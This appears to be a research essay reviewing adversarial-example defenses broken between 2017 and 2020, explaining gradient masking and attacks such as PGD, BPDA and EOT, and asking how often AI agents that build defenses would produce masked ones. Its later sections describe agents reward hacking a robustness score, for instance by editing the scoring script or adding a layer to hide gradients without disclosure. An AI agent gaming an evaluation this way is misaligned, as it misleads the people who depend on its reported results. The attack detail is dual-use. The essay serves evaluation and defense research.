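# Broken adversarial defenses from 2017 to 2020 as a base rate for AI agents that build defenses

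## Adversarial examples, defenses and AI agents that build them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A defense is a change to the model, its training or the handling of its inputs that is meant to eliminate such examples or make them harder to find. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers re-tested dozens of published defenses with attacks written for each one, and most of the claimed robustness disappeared. AI systems can now do this kind of research with little or no human help. They propose a method, write the code, run a test and keep what scores best. When the method is a defense, the failures of 2017 to 2020 are the obvious track record to consult.

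Most of that record concerns image classifiers. A digital image stores each pixel's brightness in each colour channel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The most common limit on an attacker, the ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") limit, allows every value to change at once, but none by more than a set amount, ε. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used ε = 0.031 for most of the defenses they attacked. That is about 8 of the 256 brightness levels, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and the changed image looks the same as the original to a person.

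An undefended network can fail badly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained one that read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, but a simple one-step attack with a much looser limit (ε = 0.3) cut its accuracy to 6.4%. Recent models still have this weakness. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered images to fool publicly available vision models, without needing a new attack algorithm, and found that the same images also fooled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2.

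Whether an attack counts depends on the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one nobody can show that a claim of robustness is false. In a white-box threat model, the attacker has the network's architecture, its weights and a full description of the defense. A defense that draws random numbers as it runs may keep the draws secret, but not the distribution they come from. This is deliberately generous to the attacker and follows a principle from cryptography, that security has to rest on a small secret the owner can replace, such as a key, and never on hiding the design. The threat model also limits what the attacker may do. If a defense claims to resist changes of up to ε = 0.031, someone who defeats it with changes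 of 0.1 has learned something useful but has not refuted the claim.

### The standard attack, and the defense that uses it

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). With the weights in hand, an attacker can compute for every pixel value whether raising it or lowering it makes the model's error worse. PGD starts from a random point within the limit and repeats one step:

> xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) )

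Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps, and y is the correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the slope of the loss for each pixel value, and "sign" reduces each slope to its direction, +1 or −1. The step size α sets how far each value moves. Proj moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range.

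Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using seven steps of 2 brightness levels each and letting each pixel change by at most 8 levels. A pixel with a value of 120 might start at 117 and, if its gradient stays positive, climb through 119 and 121 to 127 and stop at the limit of 128. PGD needs a useful gradient, which a defended model may lack even though adversarial examples still exist. This condition is called gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defenses they examined relied on it.

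Mądry and colleagues also built a defense out of the attack. In adversarial training a network learns from adversarial examples made against its own current weights. Written as a formula, this is one optimization problem inside another:

> min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

The weights are θ and the change to the image is δ. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack returns. For each batch, the program runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

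Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the result depends on how good the inner attack is. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network at a large ε using a one-step attack instead of PGD, it overfitted to the narrow set of examples that attack produces and had no robustness against PGD.

Adversarial training with PGD has withstood later attacks, but it lowers accuracy on unattacked images. Their larger CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy, meaning accuracy with no attack, of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classified correctly under attack, was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. Athalye and colleagues later tried to reduce robust accuracy below the level originally claimed and could not. Adversarial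 training remains a partial defense. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists an adversarially trained network with a recent add-on method at 86.36% clean accuracy and 48.10% robust accuracy under the harshest attack in its comparison.

### Why a test gives only an upper bound

The figures of 56.1%, 50.0% and 45.8% are for the same network under the same limit, and none of them is its true robust accuracy. True robust accuracy counts an image as correct only if no permitted change fools the model. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, and a limit of 8 levels allows each up to 17 settings, so the number of permitted versions of a single image is nearly 3,800 digits long. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model isn't robust on that image, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is, because an attack tries only a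 tiny fraction of the permitted versions.

A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the same images. For the same reason, an attacker needs to find only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does, which Carlini and colleagues call a "negative goal".

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, uses a very small example to show how much measured robustness depends on the choice of attacks. The example has two test images and two attacks. The first attack fools the model only on the first image, and the second attack fools it only on the second. The model's robust accuracy is 50% against either attack alone, but 0% when the attacker can use whichever attack works on each image.

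Suppose 100 attacks are tested on 100 images, and each attack works on exactly one image, different from the others. A table that lists each attack separately would show 99% robust accuracy in every row, but the true figure would be zero, because every image is vulnerable to one of the attacks. Robust accuracy should therefore be measured as the share of images on which every attack in the set fails. Adding an attack can lower that share but never raise it.

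Only a proof can give a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, and some networks have one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested a digit classifier with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The paper's attacks gave an upper bound of 93.96%, so the true figure is between the two. On CIFAR-10 with larger perturbation limits, provable defenses could not yet compete with adversarial training, and claims of robustness rested mostly on upper bounds.

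### Fixed suites and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack suite is a set of attacks chosen before the defense exists and not changed to fit it. The best-known one, AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, contains four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and differ in the loss they maximize. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, without using gradients. The settings stay the same for every defense, and an image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

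Results for three of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested show how much a suite of attacks adds to a single attack. The figures are robust accuracy in percent, with perturbations limited to 8 levels or very nearly that.

| Model | Reported by its authors | PGD, first loss | PGD, second loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
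| A defense by Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Testing the second model with the first attack alone would have given an accuracy of 89.48%, but adding one more attack reduces it to zero. The k-Winners model's accuracy is lower under the combined attacks than under the best single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. The adversarially trained model's accuracy is about the same under every gradient-based attack.

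AutoAttack is now the usual entry test for defenses. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank them, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models there with a perturbation limit of 8 levels. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defenses. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench also lists each model's best known accuracy next to its AutoAttack figure.

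An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how the defense works and constrained only by the threat model. The k-Winners defense shows how the results can differ from those of a fixed suite of attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied a version with a claimed robust accuracy of 50.0%. Its loss changes abruptly over very small distances, which makes any single gradient useless, so they averaged gradients over 20,000 random points near the image and followed the average. Robust accuracy fell to 0.16%. The fixed suite's 18.50%, possibly measured on a different version, was a valid but loose upper bound.

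Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly reports that, historically, the best way to attack most defenses was for a person to write custom code. If a defense's developers change it in response to an adaptive attack, that attack becomes one more fixed test, and somebody has to design a new one. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the test data that a model never sees in training.

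Defenses for language models, where the attacker writes text instead of altering pixels, show the same gap. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a guard against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The guard kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero but failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker could revise its prompts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports defenses that had low failure rates against fixed attack strings but failed up to 50.0% of the time against adaptive ones. The second comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the adaptive figures come from 40 cases chosen from the vulnerable ones, while the fixed figures come from all 420.

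### Agents that build defenses

*Claudini* (2026) describes an automated research loop in which AI agents invent attacks rather than defenses. The agents had a library of existing attacks, the earlier results, and a script that scores any new method under a fixed computing budget. They repeatedly proposed a method, implemented it and submitted it for scoring, with no human taking part while the loop ran. Each new method joined the pool for later rounds.

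A defense-building agent is an AI system that repeatedly proposes and tests defenses. It starts with known defenses and their scores. It proposes a change, perhaps a new layer, a different training loss or some processing of the input, then writes the code and trains the model. A script runs the attacks and returns a score, typically robust accuracy, possibly with a minimum for clean accuracy. The agent bases its next proposal on the best-scoring defenses so far and returns the top one at the end. Let S be a defense's score and R its true robust accuracy on the same images. S is never below R, and the agent selects defenses using S, not R.

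Systems of roughly this kind exist for guarding language-model agents. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes HARD, which rewrites its own runtime defenses based on the failures it observes. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) presents SkillSonar, an automatically optimized guard, and tests it first with attacks prepared before the guard was final, then with the attack generator rerun against the finished guard. In the rerun, privacy attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% with no guard. Attacks on specification integrity succeeded 43.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% with no guard. The rerun used the same attack families and three rounds of refinement as before, so it is a fairly weak adaptive test. Nobody studied the guard and designed an attack specifically for it, as Tramèr and colleagues did with k-Winners.

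A high score can mislead if the attacks stopped after too few steps or maximized an unsuitable loss. Gradient masking is another cause, and it matters most here because a loop that scores defenses with gradient-based attacks could unintentionally reward it. Suppose such a loop has produced an image classifier with a high score under a white-box threat model and an ℓ∞ limit, and nobody has yet designed an adaptive attack for it. Given what happened to the defenses that people built from 2017 to 2020, how likely is it that the score is due to masking? Is that more or less likely than for a defense with the same score in a paper by human authors?

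## How a defense can look robust by hiding its gradients

PGD gets its gradients by backpropagation. The forward pass runs the image through the network's layers and computes the loss. The backward pass then works back from the loss to the pixels, multiplying the slopes of all the layers together. If one layer's slope is zero, wrong or random, the product is too, and PGD moves the pixels in useless directions or not at all.

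The term "gradient masking" covers every case in which a defense hides its gradients. Some networks develop it during training, by learning weights that make the gradient point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues introduced the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that the defense's design necessarily causes, whether or not the designer intended it.

Suppose a defense tries to erase small changes to an image by rounding every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying it. Values of 122, 123 and 124 all become 128, so a tiny change to a pixel at 123 doesn't affect the loss. The gradient for that pixel is therefore zero and doesn't show which way an attacker should move it. But an attacker who may change the pixel by 8 levels can lower it to 115, which rounds to 112. The value that reaches the classifier then drops by 16 levels, so for this pixel the defense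 has doubled the attacker's change.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues call a gradient shattered when it is nonexistent or incorrect, as it is in the rounding example. Numerical instability and operations with no usable slope both cause this. A differentiable defense can also have the problem if following its gradient doesn't lead to a high loss.

Their remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Call the rounding step g and the classifier f, so that the defended model computes f(g(x)). Rounding changes an image only a little, so g(x) is close to x, and the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1:

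> ∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker rounds the current image x̂, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image, and applies the resulting step to the unrounded one. Suppose a pixel is at 123, which rounds to 128, and the gradient at 128 shows that a lower value would raise the loss. With steps of 2 levels, the pixel goes to 121, which still rounds to 128, and then to 119, which rounds to 112, so the attack has crossed a rounding edge that the true gradient did not reveal.

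The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) shows how little code an attacker needs to get around hidden gradients. In its example, the defense saves the image as a JPEG and reopens it. The attacker's forward pass compresses the image, and the backward pass is a single line that returns the incoming gradient unchanged.

The general form of BPDA works on any layer fⁱ without a useful gradient. The attacker finds a differentiable function g that behaves much like fⁱ and substitutes it for fⁱ on the backward pass only. Athalye and colleagues also tried using g on both passes, which attacks a slightly different network. This failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding. BPDA's gradients are only approximately right, so it often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

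Stochastic gradients come from defenses that use randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount before classifying it. The attacker can compute a gradient for one random draw, but the model will make a different draw when it classifies the altered image. Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the single gradient with an average:

> ∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) · [ ∇ₓ f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓ f(tₙ(x)) ]

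Here t is the random transformation, E is the average over all its possible draws, and t₁ to tₙ are draws that the attacker makes. The attacker doesn't need to know the defender's actual draws. Averaging n independent draws divides the noise by the square root of n, so 25 draws cut it to a fifth. Athalye and colleagues found that 10 draws per step were enough against a defense that randomly switches off neurons.

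Vanishing and exploding gradients usually come from defenses that run a long loop on the input, such as one that cleans the image over many small steps. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of all the steps, so the gradient can become too small or too large for PGD to use. Fifty steps with a slope of 0.5 each give a product of about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty with a slope of 1.5 give about 600 million.

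Reparameterization avoids the loop. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves alone:

> x = h(z), with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The attacker then searches over z instead of x. Because the loop g doesn't change h(z), the defended model's output is f(h(z)), and its gradient doesn't pass through g.

Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, a defense for handwritten digits. Defense-GAN has a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. It replaces each input with the closest picture it can get G to produce, which it finds with a long search, and classifies that picture instead. The generator can serve as h, so the attack is:

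> minimize over z: ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the new picture close to the original x. The second, ℓ, is small when the classifier gets the picture wrong, and c sets the balance between them. The attack produced an adversarial example for every digit, with an average distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for a classifier with no defense.

Those examples would defeat a Defense-GAN that always found the closest picture. The real one searches imperfectly and moves the attacker's pictures to slightly different ones, which undoes the attack. Athalye and colleagues returned to BPDA to attack the real system and succeeded on 45% of the images, leaving a robust accuracy of 55%. So an attacker who knows how a defense masks its gradients may still have to try several techniques.

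### Thermometer encoding

Buckman et al. (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, wanted to make networks less linear. On one influential account, adversarial examples exist because networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, and their idea was to break that linearity at the input. They replaced each pixel value x, on the scale from 0 to 1, with a list of l zeros and ones:

> τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, …, l

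With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 is encoded as 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds, 0.1 through 0.6, but not the other four. A brighter pixel has more ones, like a thermometer filling up.

Raising the pixel from 0.66 to 0.69 doesn't change the code. Each entry has a slope of zero except at its threshold, where it jumps and the slope is undefined. An attacker who computes the gradient with respect to the pixel therefore gets zero. But an attacker who can change the pixel by up to ε = 0.031 can raise it from 0.68 to 0.711, which switches on the seventh entry. With ten levels, a little over half of all brightness values are close enough to a threshold for the attacker to change the code.

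Buckman et al. knew that PGD couldn't run on these codes, so they designed an attack that could, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), and used it to both train and test their networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under LS-PGA was 50% with the encoding alone and about 80% with adversarial training against seven steps of the same attack. Their abstract reports an improvement over the previous best result from 50.00% to 79.16%.

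Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding with BPDA and this smooth substitute:

> τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

For 0.66, the ten entries are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding each entry up to a whole number gives back 1111110000. (The paper prints the function for rounding down, evidently by mistake, since that would give ten zeros.) Before rounding, each of the first six entries has a slope of 1, because it rises as fast as the pixel does, and the other four have a slope of 0. The attacker uses the real code on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the loss's slope with respect to the pixel is the sum of its slopes with respect to the six entries that are on. This is only a rough guide, since it ignores the seventh entry, which a brighter pixel would switch on next, but it gives PGD a direction.

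It lowered the robust accuracy of the encoding alone from 50% to 0%. Half the permitted change, ε = 0.015, was enough to lower it to 1%. The adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding had made adversarial training worse because the attack used in training, LS-PGA, was weak, so the network learned to resist weak attacks. Tramèr and colleagues later found the same problem in several defenses that combined a new idea with adversarial training and ended up less robust than adversarial training alone.

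Buckman et al. had also tested the thermometer network on adversarial examples made with a different network, an ordinary adversarially trained one. This attack used none of the thermometer network's gradients, yet it lowered accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under the attack that had full access to the network's weights. An attacker with full access can always use the first attack too, so the 80% was too high by the paper's own figures.

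### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect gradient masking. In each, an attack does worse than a weaker or more restricted attack that it should at least match.

1. One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse it has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks, made without access to the weights, beat white-box attacks. The white-box attacker has all the same information and more. Thermometer encoding showed this sign.
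3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time. With no limit the attacker could swap in a picture of something else. An unlimited attack in Defense-GAN's own evaluation fooled the strongest model less than 5% of the time.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Trying 100,000 random points within the limit is a very inefficient search, and a working gradient should beat it.
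5. A larger limit doesn't bring more success. Every change permitted under a small limit is also permitted under a larger one.

An evaluator can run these checks without understanding the defense, which helps explain their popularity. By 2022 many papers used them as a checklist. If a defense showed none of the five signs, its developers concluded that its robustness was real. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not appear in every case of masking.

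*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, parametric noise injection. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs, and the network learns during training how much noise to use. According to the paper that introduced it, the defense shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and attacked them with ten steps of PGD, both with and without EOT. With pixel changes limited to 4 levels out of 255, robust accuracy against PGD without EOT was 50.94% for the network with no noise and 60.60% for the one with noise in its weights. When EOT averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%. The noise had only hidden the gradient, and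 the noisy network was less robust than the one without noise. The same reversal appeared in all 16 noisy networks they tested, across two architectures and two limits on pixel changes.

The checklist probably misses this defense because its gradients are noisy but still useful. PGD makes more progress with more steps, so it still beats a one-step attack, as it should. In the experiment above, accuracy was 60.60% under ten-step PGD and 71.24% under the one-step attack. All five signs detect attacks that have failed badly, so they may all miss an attack that works but leaves accuracy 16 points higher than a better attack would.

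So an evaluator who finds a warning sign knows that an attack is failing, but finding none doesn't rule out masked gradients. If most masked defenses show at least one sign, a defense that shows none is less likely to be masked. A single counterexample isn't enough to estimate how much less likely. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist and say that even this may not catch every case.

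Papers still cite the absence of these signs as evidence that a defense does not mask its gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* argues that its networks do not, because attacks on them get stronger with more steps and larger perturbation limits, and because the gradient-free Square Attack is the weakest in its suite. *Fluently Lying* (2026), which studies an object detector, says the "primary signature" of obfuscated gradients is that transfer attacks beat white-box attacks. It does not see this in the detector and takes that as evidence that the detector's gradients are sound, but it leaves testing with the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

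A more direct check compares the gradient with the actual behavior of the loss. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defense based on randomized filters, moves each image a small distance η forward and backward along a random direction v and computes

> [ L(x + ηv, y) − L(x − ηv, y) ] / 2η

The measured slope should equal the slope that the gradient predicts for that direction, and in the paper's tests the two were close. This check can catch a bug in the gradient code, but thermometer encoding would pass it. At a brightness of 0.66, a move of 0.01 either way leaves the code unchanged, so the measured slope and the gradient are both zero and agree. *DRIFT* therefore also reports the gradient's length, with a median of 1.67, which rules out a gradient that has vanished. It doesn't rule out a gradient that is accurate at the starting point but leads PGD to get stuck a few steps later.

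### What masking is easily confused with

Real robustness and masking can give the same score under the same attack, which may fail because no successful changes exist within the limit or because it misses the ones that do. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (Bender, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that the two are hard to tell apart because a defense can have some of each. The adversarially trained thermometer network was such a mixture. A better attack removed at least 50 of its 80 points, and up to 30 may have been real.

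*Keep It Real* (2025) compares two defenses that run the image through a learned compression model before classifying it. The first, Hyperprior, held up well against attacks that used gradients computed through the compressor but failed against black-box attacks and BPDA, so its apparent robustness came from gradient masking. The second uses a compressor that produces realistic-looking reconstructions. Against it, the true gradients gave the best attack or close to it, so most of its robustness within ordinary perturbation limits looks real. At a limit of 16 levels, BPDA sometimes did better than the true gradients, so this defense may also involve some masking.

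An attack can also fail because it uses a poor loss function, even if it finds the true maximum of that function. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish this from masking, which makes the loss hard to maximize. For example, an attack on a model with ten classes might have two permitted versions of an image to choose from. On version A, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.20 and each of the others about 0.09. On version B, it gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, which is 1.61 for A and 0.80 for B. An attack that maximizes this loss picks A, which the model still classifies correctly, although B would have fooled it.

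The defense by Pang and colleagues held up against PGD with one loss and collapsed under PGD with another, and nobody had to repair or bypass the network's gradients between the two runs. The Square Attack had also beaten the first version of PGD, which is one of the five warning signs. This sign indicates a problem with the attack but doesn't identify the cause. A defense that survives only because the attack used a badly chosen loss should count as broken, but not as masking its gradients.

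A defense can also look robust because its builders tuned it to the attacks they used. It may have good gradients and still fail against an attack that produces a different kind of adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues broke a detector that had learned to recognize images from existing attacks. Their attack ignored the detector and looked for images that the classifier would misclassify with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these images as normal. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey combined with a testing tool, cites a benchmark of 16 models in which accuracy under the worst of nine attacks was below random guessing, even where average accuracy had improved.

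A new attack will often expose this kind of tuning without modification, whereas masking tends to defeat every attack that relies on the raw gradient, old or new, until somebody repairs the gradient or uses an attack that doesn't need it. A defense can have both problems. The detector depended on finding an image's nearest neighbors, a step that gradient descent handles badly, and Athalye and colleagues count it among the seven defenses with obfuscated gradients.

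### Design, accident and deliberate reward hacks

People sometimes mask gradients on purpose and say so. The paper that proposed k-Winners-Take-All presented the loss of useful gradients as the way the defense works, but this did not achieve what the paper predicted.

Thermometer encoding masked gradients as a side effect of its design. Buckman et al. intended it to break the network's linearity. They recognized that standard attacks wouldn't run on the encoded inputs, built one that would, and published the transfer-attack result that counted against their defense. Although they did most of what a careful evaluator should do, the accuracy under attack they reported was still 50 percentage points too high.

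Masking can also occur in networks that weren't built as defenses. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) trained ordinary networks to read marks on ballot papers and found that some became so confident in training that they returned gradients of exactly zero. When a network's score for one of two classes is about 17 higher than for the other, the probability is so close to 1 that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1. The slope of the usual loss with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability minus the correct probability, which here is 1 − 1 = 0. Backpropagation multiplies the other terms by that zero. A modified loss function made the attack work again.

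Compressing a network for small devices can have the same effect. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes networks that look resistant to gradient attacks because their operators heavily round the internal numbers to save memory. An attacker can get around this by making the adversarial examples on the original, unrounded network. Training settings can also mask gradients. *Auto-ART* cites work that traces inflated results for TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training, to masking caused by certain hyperparameters. It also cites evaluations of defenses that clean images with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, where the fault was in the test code's gradient calculation rather than in the defense.

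A reward hack is a result that earns the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. If intent doesn't matter, every masked defense with a high score is a reward hack. A reward hack is deliberate only if the builder knows, or at least expects, that the score will be wrong and pursues it anyway. Editing the scoring script is an obvious case. Another is working out that a certain layer will give PGD a gradient of zero, adding the layer for that reason, and reporting the result as robustness.

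The same line of code can belong to any of these cases. One builder adds a rounding layer believing it will remove small perturbations. Another adds it to save memory and then notices that the robustness score has gone up. A third adds it to keep PGD from getting useful gradients, and doesn't disclose this. The resulting networks and scores are identical, and the same BPDA attack breaks all three, so only the builders' reasons and the wording of their reports differ.

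The cheating rates that researchers have measured for AI agents therefore don't show how often agents' defenses rely on masking. A reviewer who looks for tampering with the test, or for a stated plan to fool it, will catch the third builder and clear the other two. Suppose 40 of 100 high-scoring defenses rely on masking, and the builder meant to deceive in 2 of those 40. A perfect count of cheating would include those 2 and miss the other 38, whose builders were honest. A reviewer would have to attack the defenses to find all 40. Some cheating also has nothing to do with gradients, so a cheating count sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on masking.

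## The defenses broken between 2017 and 2020

Most of the record comes from four papers that report attacks on other people's defenses. Each team chose its targets by a different rule, and some defenses appear in more than one paper.

### Ten detectors (2017)

By 2017, so many attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed that some researchers tried to detect and reject the examples instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined the ten methods in the first seven papers that proposed such detectors. Because they chose the papers by release date, they had little room to pick easy targets.

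They tested each detector against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that the detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method but doesn't have its weights, so it has to train a similar model and practice on that. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the weights of both the classifier and the detector.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than originally reported, even against the attacker who didn't know about them. The original tests had mostly used old, weak attacks. One detector, a small network that takes the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of the adversarial examples from two such attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of normal images.

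The perfect-knowledge attack has to fool the classifier and the detector at once. For detectors that are themselves networks, Carlini and Wagner merged the two into a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial", whose score is

> G(x)ₙ₊₁ = ( D(x) + 1 ) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

Here Z(x)ⱼ is the classifier's score for class j, n is the number of real classes, and D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector flags the image. Suppose the top real class scores 8. If the detector gives 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and G chooses it. If the detector gives −0.5, the extra class scores 4 and G chooses the top real class. An ordinary attack that makes G choose a wrong real class has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector.

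The merged attack easily defeated the detector networks. Two of them had caught at least 98% of adversarial digits when the attacker ignored them. The merged attack succeeded 100% of the time against both, and the average change to the image (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) rose only from 2.05 with no detector to 2.26 and 2.31.

Another detector looked for unusual patterns in the pixels and seemed to work on handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner found that it was responding to the image borders, where pixels in that dataset are almost always exactly zero and standard attacks made them slightly positive. The difference between normal and attacked images disappeared on CIFAR-10, and even on digits an attacker could avoid detection by restricting which patterns to change.

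The detector that held up best ran the classifier 30 times, switching off different neurons at random each time, and rejected images on which the outputs varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The attack's loss included the measure of variation, which came from the network's probabilities. These range over several orders of magnitude, so no fixed weight could balance the measure against the rest of the loss. Carlini and Wagner then dropped the measure and looked for images that many copies of the network, each with random neurons switched off, would all misclassify in the same way. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times larger than usual, though still too small to see. They called the detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken".

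An informed attacker could evade all ten detectors. These results measure how much an attacker has to change an image, not accuracy within a fixed limit, so they are hard to compare with later ones. Seven of the ten had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. A rebuilt detector may be weaker than the original, particularly the one that reads inner layers, which they found very difficult to train.

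### Nine defenses from one conference (2018)

Athalye and colleagues used a stricter selection rule. They took every defense accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. This rule excluded two defenses with proofs and one that claimed robustness only against black-box attacks, leaving nine. The nine included a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), although its authors said they didn't intend it as a defense.

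The table gives claimed and remaining accuracy under attack. A dash means Athalye and colleagues give no claimed figure. Limits are ℓ∞, which caps the change to each pixel, unless marked ℓ2, which caps the overall size of the change.

| Defense | Images and limit | Claimed | Remaining | Obfuscated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% | Shattered |
| LID detector | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | – | 5% | Shattered |
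| Input transformations | ImageNet, ℓ2 | over 60% | 0% | Shattered |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | – | 0% | Stochastic |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | Stochastic |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% | Vanishing |
| Defense-GAN | Digits, ℓ2 | attack success under 5% | 55% | Vanishing |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | – | 47% | None |
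| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% | None |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of those seven as completely broken, including PixelDefend, which kept 9% accuracy, and they count Defense-GAN as partially broken. The LID figure is probably too high, because the paper's appendix gives 2% accuracy at half the limit, and a larger limit can only help the attacker.

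The researchers who proposed these defenses had tested them, and several had considered white-box attacks in particular. Stochastic activation pruning switches off some neurons at random in every layer each time the network runs, and scales up the rest to compensate. Its developers tested it with a single step along the gradient. One step can be a reasonable quick test of an ordinary network, but in a randomized network it follows the gradient from just one random draw, with no later steps to average out the error.

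Athalye and colleagues averaged over several draws at every step and also fixed a numerical fault in which division by numbers close to zero made the gradients explode. They report that accuracy on their own re-implementation of the defense fell to 9% at a limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

Xie and colleagues, who proposed random resizing and padding, came closer to the right attack. Their defense enlarges each image from 299 pixels across to a random size of up to 330 and places it at a random position in a frame 331 pixels across. That gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. They tested an attack that ignored the randomness, one that assumed a single fixed combination, and one that had to succeed on a small fixed set of combinations. The last was the strongest, reducing accuracy to 32.8% on images that the network had originally classified correctly.

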